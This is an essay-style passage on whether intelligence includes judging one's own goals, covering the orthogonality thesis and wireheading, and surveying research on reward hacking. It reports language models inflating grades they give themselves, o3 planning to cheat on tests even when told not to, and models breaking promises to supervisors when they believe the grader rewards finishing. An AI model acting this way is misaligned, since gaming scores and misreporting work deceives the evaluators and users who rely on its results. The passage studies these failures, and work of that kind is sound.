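| The soldier saves unrelated comrades | Harmed | Usually harmed | Helped |

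Sternberg calls individual adaptation a "biologically vacuous concept" and finds it hard to imagine a definition of intelligence that stops at saving one's own life. Someone might have to choose between their own life and thousands of others, and he thinks a definition covering such cases would require a moral judgment. He says his own argument holds whether we consider genes or the species, since climate change threatens both. But the distinction matters in the soldier's case, because his act helps his group and usually not his genes. The genetic standard also oddly implies that a mathematician who decides not to have children has acted unintelligently.

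If we judge by the group's survival, we have to say which group. The soldier's death may help his platoon but prolong a war that is bad for everyone else. For robots, this standard can count even a useful shutdown as a failure. When an old robot switches itself off so that a new one can use its power, more rooms get cleaned, but the pair survives less well because only one robot is still running.

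It is also unclear whether the bee and the cell have ended themselves. Fisher, in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, suggests building an AI as a single individual with many replaceable parts, like a colony of ants or honeybees. If the colony is the agent, it loses a part when the bee dies but keeps running. The cell's death is even easier to see as the loss of a part.

Bruiger thinks inflexibility doesn't make instincts any less intelligent, provided they serve the organism. According to *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)*, Alfred Binet, who helped create the first intelligence test, even concluded that single-celled protozoa were intelligent. Ryle's test is harder to pass. The cell responds to chemical signals, and we can explain what it does without supposing that it considered alternatives. Bees can learn, so the bee may well be intelligent in other ways, but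 she presumably doesn't foresee that this sting will kill her or weigh her life against the colony's.

Unlike the cell, the soldier would have stayed where he was if he had noticed that the grenade was a dud, and he would have thrown it back if he had had time. Fisher suggests that an AI that knows it must die one day might likewise try to preserve itself only until the best time to die. The soldier's act shows far more intelligence than the cell's, but neither individual nor group survival can explain the difference, because both acts destroy the individual and help the group.

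Some people give their lives without saving anyone else's. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite hunger strikers and martyrs to argue that an agent's goals have no fixed order of importance. The expectation of being fed is normally very strong, but people also learn expectations from those around them. A martyr who dies rather than renounce a belief may help neither their genes nor their group. Under an adaptation-based definition, the act would then be unintelligent, even if the martyr had considered it carefully for years.

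### Is adaptation the wrong test?

Chen mainly objects that these definitions count too many things as intelligent. Some viruses can infect several species, and microscopic animals called tardigrades survive freezing and very high pressure. Migrating birds are also well adapted, but their journeys are partly instinctive. Chen also mentions small jumping spiders that vary their movements to suit their prey, but this example is less convincing because such adjustment looks like a modest form of intelligence.

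Chen also objects that adaptation concerns the environment an agent already has, and so neglects planning for the future. This objection works better against narrow adaptation than against Sternberg's broad version, because someone who builds a dam or moves to a safer valley before a flood has adapted in the broad sense and had to plan ahead to do so.

Finally, Chen notes that adaptation does not explain why people sometimes consider self-sacrifice intelligent. Sternberg could answer that the soldier's act was adaptive for the group. But that would treat the soldier's act the same as the cell's, and it would not explain the martyr's.

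Chen considers repairing the definition by counting only adaptations that are based on an individual's beliefs and desires. This would exclude the virus and probably the cell, while the soldier could still qualify. Chen rejects the repair because it would make the definition less exact and harder to test. It would also still exclude the martyr, whose act was based on beliefs and desires but was not an adaptation. To include the martyr, we would have to define success by the agent's desires, and survival would then matter only for agents that wanted it or needed it for something else.

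## Intelligence as the ability to judge one's own goals

If we measure an agent's success by its own goals, it can be highly intelligent while wanting something worthless. Many people find this hard to accept because they think a really intelligent robot would eventually ask whether a low count of registered messes is worth having. On this view, a wireheader lacks an important part of intelligence, however cleverly it reached its reward.

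In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter describes an argument they have had repeatedly. They ask a sceptic to imagine a machine that goes through all possible actions and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. The sceptic replies that such a machine "would not be truly intelligent". The commenter answers that the definition doesn't matter, because the machine would be dangerous whatever we called it. That answer is fair in a discussion of danger, but it doesn't help us decide what "intelligent" should mean.

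Another commenter calls wireheading a valid solution to the goals that designers usually give their machines. Even if we think the solution is fake, the agent itself has to reject it. Those who want a wider definition of intelligence think a sufficiently intelligent agent would do so.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not make an agent reject a worthless goal. According to the thesis, nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, but Bostrom also thinks a machine with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human values.

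The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. The robot can work out by reasoning that the tape will hold and that the floor underneath is dirty, but not which of these to care about. Even the belief that a clean floor would be good has no effect on a robot that doesn't want what is good. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal.

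Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose that believing something is good always creates some desire for it. A robot that believed a clean floor was good would then want one, but it might want a low count much more. Or it might be very intelligent without ever forming that belief, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

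*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. What an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is plausible for animals, but it shows only that intelligence evolved together with some values, not that it enables an agent to tell good values from bad ones. Some of the rats in Olds's experiments preferred electrical stimulation of their brains to food, even though their intelligence had also evolved.

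People's behaviour provides another argument against the thesis. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception. If smarter people reason better in general, we should expect them to reason better about morality too. But human scientists start with broadly similar desires, including some concern for other people, so their behaviour doesn't show how intelligence would affect a mind without that concern. Dung concludes that a superintelligence could have bad goals.

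### Instrumental and general intelligence

A more careful case for the wider definition comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They examine a well-known argument that AI threatens humanity:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses a risk to humanity's existence.

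Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we interpret them charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but may be much greater, and includes the ability to reflect on goals. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals. On this reading, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

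They next try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second looks false. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of time. We would expect a mind much better than ours at everything to be capable of the same.

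If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program can beat every human and still have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider facts outside the game, for example that it needs electricity or that it could win by killing its opponents. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider "frame", and they ask why a machine that can do this would not also question its own goal. They consider it arbitrary to suppose, as the usual account does, that an improved Go program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

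The same question applies to the robot with the tape. It had to see the sensor as an object it could cover, instead of taking the readings as given. If it could do that, why couldn't it also ask whether the readings were worth caring about?

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference between the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general decides which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. But the general is still serving a goal she already had. Giving up the battle is like giving up a subgoal, which even a paperclip maximiser would do. The example would show her judging her final goal only if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

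### What would the agent compare its goal with?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, though it might not do so often. He denies that this would usually lead it to change the goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips that would result. It will therefore almost always keep its goal, for the same reason that most agents protect theirs.

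Our cleaning robot could go through the same exercise. Suppose it correctly predicts the results of pursuing each of two goals for a day:

| Goal it would pursue | Messes registered | Messes left on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A low count | 0 | 25 |
| A clean floor | 8 | 1 |

A robot whose goal is a low count will look at the first column of results and keep that goal, and one whose goal is a clean floor will look at the second and do the same. Both have considered the alternative, and neither has made a mistake. To say that one of them chose the better goal, we need a reason from outside the table to prefer one column to the other.

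Häggström also answers the complaint about thoughts that the machine can't reach. "Accessible" could mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that it can also conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent machine can consider anything we can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins, and the Go program would reject it because it is intelligent.

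People change their final goals, or seem to. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion, since we often don't know what we want. A machine with a precisely defined goal has no need to experiment. He compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

Müller and Cannon mention that we often reflect on our goals when they conflict, which this explanation leaves out. A woman who wants a brilliant career and close friendships may notice that the first is ruining the second and decide to work less. She is judging one goal by its effect on another, so she isn't confused and doesn't need a standard from outside her own desires. A robot that wanted both a low count and a clean office could reject the tape in the same way, but a robot with only one final goal couldn't, however intelligent it was. Humans may therefore be able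 to revise their goals largely because they have many of them.

### Could the standard come from morality?

Perhaps an intelligent agent could find a standard that doesn't depend on what it already wants. For this to be possible, according to Häggström, there would have to be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and knowing them would have to make the agent act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

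Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that, if it is true, it would defeat much of his argument. He had said that a machine which gave up paperclips for a worthier goal could never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. That assumes stable final goals of this kind are possible, which they may not be if the Tall Order is true.

Philosophers disagree about all three claims. Müller and Cannon cite Kant, who held that more rational beings have better moral insight and more motivation to follow it, whereas Hume denied this. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but unable to understand them fully. Dung also thinks that people misunderstand what internalism implies when they argue from it and realism that a superintelligence would be moral.

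Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not imply that the wireheader has made a mistake, because a goal can be worthless without being immoral. Someone who spends a free afternoon counting blades of grass harms nobody, and neither does a robot that wireheads in an empty building. To show that these agents have made a mistake, we would need truths about what is worth wanting as well as about right and wrong.

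### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit invented a man whose desires seem mistaken in this way. He cares about his future pains and pleasures like anyone else, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as we would. But on any other day, he would rather face agony next Tuesday than the slightest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about this. He knows how much it will hurt, that it will happen to him, and that Tuesday is just a name in a calendar.

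Parfit considers this preference irrational. If he is right, desires can be open to criticism even when the person has all the facts and chooses suitable means. That counts against the view that reason cannot assess ends.

Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. The man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since he could be superb at planning and finding means to his ends. If he has a fault, it is that his values are bad or that he lacks a richer kind of rationality that responds to good reasons. The orthogonality thesis concerns only intelligence, so the example doesn't refute it.

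To test this reply, suppose the man has an appointment for a mildly painful operation on Wednesday. On Monday he pays $50 to move it to Tuesday, when it will be agonising because the anaesthetist is away. On Tuesday morning he cares about that day's pain in the normal way, so he pays another $50 to move it back. He now has his original appointment and is $100 poorer. We can criticise this failure of planning without criticising his desires.

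But a better planner would foresee this and, on Monday, make the new appointment impossible to cancel. On Tuesday he would be in agony. Greater skill would get him more of what he wanted on Monday but make his life worse, so Bostrom seems right that the man's fault is not a lack of skill. Those who want a wider definition of intelligence can reply that this is why skill isn't enough.

The wireheading robot resembles this man only if it cares about messes in general but not about those its taped-over sensor misses. That exception would be as arbitrary as the man's exception for Tuesdays, because a mess is the same whether or not the sensor registers it. But if the robot has only ever wanted a low count, it isn't making an exception.

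### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Some critics think they can show that a machine is unintelligent by pointing to its absurd plan, without judging its goal. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a story in which a superintelligent machine, programmed to maximise human happiness, in effect wireheads humanity by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. Loosemore points out that we would doubt the sanity of a person who suggested this, so it is odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

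His main argument is that the machine contradicts itself:

1. An intelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its concepts may be vague, its probabilities may be inaccurate, and it may have ended a search too early.
2. Its makers tell it that the drip is the result of such an error.
3. The machine goes ahead anyway, as if its conclusion could not be wrong.
4. It therefore acts against what it knows about itself, and is too incoherent to count as superintelligent.

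Loosemore calls the assumption behind the third step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a machine with this flaw to notice it and redesign itself to take more of the context into account. He also accuses Legg and Hutter of "sleight of hand" for replacing the ordinary meaning of intelligence with one under which such a machine counts as intelligent. In his view, a more rigorous definition is welcome only if it clarifies the ordinary one.

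Rob Bensinger, who debated Loosemore online, replied that understanding what the makers meant is different from caring about it. A superintelligent machine may know what we value better than we do, but this knowledge is part of its picture of the world, and its utility function need not give any weight to what we value. Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted in *varieties of doom*, he writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant.

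*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, places the problem in the third step. A machine can accept that its beliefs may be wrong without regarding its goal as something that could be mistaken.

Suppose two robots have taped over their sensors, and we tell them we didn't mean them to do that. One wants a low count, and the other wants to do whatever we meant. Both believe us. The first learns that somebody may try to remove its tape, while the second learns that its plan has failed, and takes the tape off. If the second robot left the tape on, it would be incoherent in the way Loosemore describes. The first robot can leave it on without contradicting anything it believes or wants.

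Loosemore answers that the machine in the story is supposed to sincerely pursue the goal its makers described, and that they could include in that goal a requirement to check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had worried that such a machine might rewire its makers' brains so that they would approve. Loosemore replies that the machine would have to ask them first before doing that, too.

This is right if the machine's goal is to get permission in advance, but not if its goal is to hear the word "yes". The makers have to give it the correct goal. Bensinger stresses that they can't leave this to the finished machine, because by the time it is clever enough to work out which goal they should have given it, it will already want the one it has.

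*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether a superintelligent agent would have such a primitive understanding of human instructions. Its example of a system with the wrong goal is one that collects keys and ignores chests, and it notes that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. This is good evidence that advanced systems will understand us. To find out whether they also care, we have to look at what they do when the actions that earn a high score differ from the intended task.

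Loosemore's argument therefore succeeds only if the machine is trying to do what we meant. If the machine is trying to do something else, we would have to judge its goal to call it unintelligent.

### Might a wise machine choose to stop?

An intelligent machine that can reject worthless goals might conclude that every goal is worthless, though people who expect it to have this ability usually imagine that it will find better goals. One argument is that every goal is ultimately pointless, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see this and therefore switch itself off.

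The last step doesn't follow, because if every goal is pointless, so is the goal of switching off. A robot that assigns 0 to every outcome, including cleaning, resting in a corner and shutdown, has no reason to choose any of them. If it also subtracts 0.01 for each hour of electricity, shutdown scores highest, but then the robot values saving electricity, so not everything is pointless to it. The argument needs a value premise, such as that effort without a reason is bad, or that an agent should stop unless it has a good reason to go on.

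The argument also assumes that an agent will drop a goal once it sees that nothing makes the goal objectively worthwhile. If Hume was right, that discovery does not by itself change what the agent wants. A robot that wants a clean floor can accept that clean floors have no objective value and still keep mopping.

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) describes a thought experiment in which a machine reaches a similar conclusion out of kindness. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, and that people should therefore not have children. The machine is an altruistic superintelligence that fully respects our interests, knows far more about our minds than we do, and reasons better about ethics.

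The machine discovers that conscious beings suffer much more than they realise, and that their good experiences almost never even balance out the bad. We fail to notice because evolution has given us an "existence bias", which makes us do almost anything to go on living. The machine also finds that we intuitively consider it morally more urgent to relieve suffering than to make happy people happier. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

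Metzinger claims that the scenario is possible without contradiction, not that it will happen, and he notes that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone who is already alive. He also admits that its empirical premise, that suffering is so common, may be false. New technology or meditation might make it false, at least for people.

The value premise is that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Suppose a future life would contain 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If they count equally, the life is worth 60 − 40 = 20. If suffering counts double, it is worth 60 − 80 = −20, and the machine would prefer that the life never began. The verdict changes at a weight of 1.5. The machine could not learn what this weight should be by measuring experiences, even if it measured every one on Earth.

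In Metzinger's thought experiment, the machine gets the weight it gives to suffering from us. Metzinger doesn't believe in objective moral facts, and his machine only tries to make our existing intuitions consistent. It therefore reaches a surprising conclusion about how to serve our interests, which is its final goal, but doesn't judge that goal worthless. This fits Häggström's account of reflection quite well. People who don't share the intuition about suffering, or who give it less weight, have no reason to accept the conclusion.

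The conclusion also concerns conscious beings, so it doesn't directly imply that the machine should switch itself off. If the machine can't suffer, existing causes it no suffering, and it may need to stay on to carry out its plans. Metzinger does say that a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem ending its existence if it saw good reasons to do so, or no positive reasons to continue. It would have no existence bias to overcome, but a lack of reasons to continue is not by itself a reason to stop, so this remark needs the same extra premise as the argument from pointlessness.

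### "Wise" and "intelligent"

The wider definition captures a distinction that people often make, usually with the word "wise". *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) observes that we call it wise to be intellectually humble or to apply the lessons of experience, but not to solve tricky integrals or crack clever jokes. Someone who is brilliant at integrals but ruins their life for a trivial prize strikes most of us as intelligent but unwise, and we could describe the wireheader the same way.

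*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) recommends keeping wisdom and intelligence separate because "wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it". Using one word for both would hide a difference that matters in practice. If we heard only that a robot was unintelligent, we wouldn't know whether it was unable to find the tape or had found it and used it.

Wisdom also needs a standard for good goals. Several of the psychological theories reviewed in *Imagining and building wise machines* include one. For example, "balance theory" defines wisdom as using one's knowledge and skills for the common good, guided by positive ethical values. Other standards lead to quite different verdicts on our robots:

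| What makes a goal good | The robot with the tape | The robot that switched itself off |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the common good | Chose badly, since the office stays dirty | Chose badly, unless it was doing more harm than good |
| It produces as much pleasure as possible | Chose well if reward feels pleasant to it and outweighs what others lose | Chose badly if it could have felt or caused more pleasure than pain |
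| It prevents as much suffering as possible | Chose well only if this spares more suffering than the dirt causes | Chose well if staying on would have caused more suffering |

The second standard can favour wireheading on an enormous scale. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. If maximising pleasure were the correct goal, a machine that judged its goals perfectly might turn everything it could reach into hedonium, including us. Adopting the wider definition to exclude wireheaders may therefore fail, because it could count this one as intelligent.

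We could avoid choosing a standard by requiring only that an intelligent agent be able to examine its goals, whatever it concludes. This requirement seems reasonable, and it would exclude a chess program that can think only about chess, but it wouldn't exclude every wireheader. A reward-seeker might be able to explain why people value clean floors, give the best arguments against caring about reward, and check its own desires for conflicts. If it still wanted only reward, it would pass the test and go back to wireheading.

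To exclude that agent, the definition has to require it not only to be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, but also to answer correctly. This requirement makes the definition much less exact, because two testers who disagree about ethics may never agree on the right answer, even if they agree on how quickly a robot found the tape and how well it hid it from the staff. *Architectural Wisdom* notes that researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but at best individual cases as evidence of wisdom.

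## Wireheading and shutdown in trained AI systems

An ideal agent takes whatever action best serves its goal, so we can work out what it will do without running it. Trained systems are less predictable. A trained system may miss a shortcut, find it but not use it, or use it even though doing the task would have brought more reward. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of these happens and whether a system that takes the shortcut can still do its task.

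### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, set their own reward. The models had three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and followed one of three rules:

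- **Control:** The reward is an outside measure of how good the answer is.
- **Honest:** The model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignores the grade.
- **Selfgrade:** The model's own grade is the reward.

The last two rules differ only in whether the grade counts toward the reward. If grades rise further above the quality of the answers under the third rule, control over the reward must be the cause.

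Africa and Ting prove that an ideal reward maximiser would cheat here. Suppose a top grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest work gives at most r, which is less than 1. A model that gives itself the top grade gets at least 1 − r more than it would from honest work at that step, and it gives up nothing later because the top grade will still be available. If honest summaries get 0.2, for example, cheating adds 0.8 each time.

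On the summaries, Llama's reward under the third rule rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside measure, its accuracy was about 0.20. Grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap was only about 0.20 even when grades counted.

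Llama had mostly abandoned the task. It may have lost ability, or it may never have learned to write better summaries, since the third rule gave no extra reward for them. Restoring the outside measure and seeing how quickly accuracy recovered would help to show which. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. It resembles the skilful robot that fakes its score and keeps cleaning, although nothing rewarded Mistral for being right.

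Letting a model choose its reward can also have stranger results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model in 60 separate runs on questions mostly about itself, and rewarded each answer with the number from 0 to 9 that the model gave it. Training rewarded the model for giving answers that it then rated highly, but did not directly reward it for naming a high number. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, and another produced a model that wrote strings of hyphenated words. A third model began announcing that its answer was complete and deserved full marks, which is the closest of the three to wireheading. Zhong calls the work a toy project, but all 60 runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order, so control over the reward did not by itself determine how the model used it.

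### Agents that can satisfy themselves

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studied much simpler agents in a small grid world. They had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They had a reward for reaching the goal and an internal signal loosely modelled on hunger. Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew until the agent did something to relieve it.

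The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The internal reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The sum of these rewards over an episode is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the intermediate values cancel. Since the drive is never negative, the total can't exceed 0.75. Designers often assume that a limit like this makes a signal safe, because an agent can gain little by gaming it. Metoyer tested this assumption by giving the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero.

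The best plan is to use the reset once or twice and also do the task. Resetting at the start earns 0.75. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest route, earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. The total is about 1.7, minus a small amount for the needs that grow back on the way. An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75.

The agents did not find this plan. With the reset available, they learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without. When Metoyer replayed the failed agents from the first task and discounted later rewards, they averaged about 0.7, less than half of what a good plan would have earned. These agents did badly at both the task and earning reward, unlike the robot with the tape, which earns plenty of reward but doesn't clean the floors well.

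Saying that they had learned to wirehead would also be misleading. An agent acting at random would use the reset on about 14% of steps. These agents used it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the settings, and the rest of their behaviour was also close to random. Metoyer had predicted that agents would partly learn to reach the goal and then stop, but only 7 of 77 runs fitted that pattern, and most of the agents never learned to reach the goal at all.

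Metoyer then charged the agents for each use of the reset. The table gives the results for one version of the first task.

| What the agent had | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| No internal signal | 11 of 20 |
| Internal signal, no reset | 20 of 20 |
| Internal signal, free reset | 1 of 20 |
| Internal signal, reset costing 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| Internal signal, reset costing 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
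| Internal signal, reset costing 1 | 20 of 20 |

Without the reset, the signal helped agents a great deal, presumably because it rewarded them for picking up the key and opening the door long before they first reached the goal. An agent whose needs are already close to zero gets almost no reward for either step. But this can't fully explain why agents with a free reset did worse, since they also did much worse than agents with no internal signal.

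With a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still used it at least once per episode, and all 20 learned the task. The learning method could therefore handle the task even when agents tampered. The agents and their world are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about language models. But they show that when an agent neglects a task for an internal reward, it can be a failure of learning, even judged only by how much reward the agent gets.

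### Siding with the grader

Most language models can't set their own reward, because a separate system called a grader scores their answers during training. Turner claims that such training need not produce a model whose goal is reward. This is hard to test, because a model whose goal is to get a high score from the grader and one whose goal is to do the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards doing the task.

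In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what the model believes. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, it was the other way round. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

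| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

We can compare the rows using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the earlier version, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. In the later version, the same belief multiplied the odds by about 68, or (0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91).

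Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding tests, where the disagreement was about harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the models' choices changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible.

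Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model might behave this way only to avoid being changed, so the result doesn't establish that o3 pursues reward for its own sake. The tendency may also vary between tasks and between models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a short course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training has the effect it had on o3.

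The kind of training may matter as well as the amount. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and others, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

If a model trains for 1,000 rounds split evenly between two environments, a habit that is useful in only one of them gets about 500 rounds of practice. With 100 environments, it gets about 10. Asking what will score well is useful in every environment, so it gets 1,000 rounds in both cases. According to *Physics of RL*, even if a system rarely thinks about reward at first, training it in enough different environments can make this way of thinking dominate. The rarer it is at first, the more varied the environments need to be.

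This reasoning doesn't depend on flaws in the rewards, unlike the argument about the robot that skips the dirt under the rug. But it assumes that what a model learns about getting high scores from one grader carries over to others. Otherwise, seeking reward is just another habit limited to the setting where the model learned it.

### Do more capable systems cheat more?

A model can hack its reward without seeking it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of the boat that circles for points, which has no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, as when it considers faking its test results but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. A more capable reward-seeker could therefore cheat more, because it finds more ways to cheat, or less, because it is better at predicting when it will be caught.

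So far, more capable models seem to cheat more. In a study described by NIST, the US government's standards institute, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common tests that no model could pass without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Metoyer cites a similar finding by Pan and colleagues about agents with badly specified rewards.

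But the same model, with the same ability, can cheat at very different rates on different tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers two sets of tasks. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set. On the other, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see exactly how the tests computed its score, though those tasks may also have been harder.

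Training can also affect how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that someone had trained to cheat on tests. Changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. There is no reason to think this training made the model much smarter. Newer models tend to be both more capable and more heavily trained on automatically scored tasks, so comparing them with older models can't easily separate the effects of capability from those of training.

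METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks as the models and offers them money for high scores, but it knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. The professionals had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them. Still, their record suggests that someone can be capable of finding such shortcuts and yet rarely use them.

Unlike the boat's circling, o3's shortcuts often can't be explained as a failure to understand what its designers wanted. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation but planned to hand in the scoring software's own answer. When METR asked whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten trials. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its shortcuts were fine.

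On one task, METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the instructions said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences. METR notes that o3 may have seen through this story or treated the task as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. But if o3 knew what the user wanted, we can't explain its cheating as a misunderstanding of the task.

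METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It had presumably learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept doing so in a similar setting. It may have wanted a high score, or it may have cheated out of a habit that no longer served any goal. On Ryle's account, cheating out of habit would be less intelligent, but the two would look the same on a single test.

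### How evaluators score a cheat

Evaluators have to decide what to do with a score that a model got by cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains one common measure of ability, the time horizon. Human experts attempt many tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes. A curve fitted to the model's results shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the curve passes through 50% at tasks that take the experts two hours, its time horizon is two hours, however quickly the model itself works.

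METR (2026) defines cheating as raising one's score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs and change the scores where necessary. METR normally counts cheating as a failure.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two, cheats on five and fails the other three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (two out of five) if the tasks it cheated on are excluded. This choice made a very large difference to the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup.

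| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Goal that defines success |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) | The tester's |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | The one that the score encodes |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) | The tester's, on the remaining runs |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its tasks are too short to measure very long horizons reliably, and excluding the runs where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Excluding them also amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the model abilities that matter for AI research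 are also getting harder to measure.

Counting cheats as failures means judging the model by the intended task. NIST defends this approach for testing. It argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model's solution went against the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model meant to cheat or should have known better.

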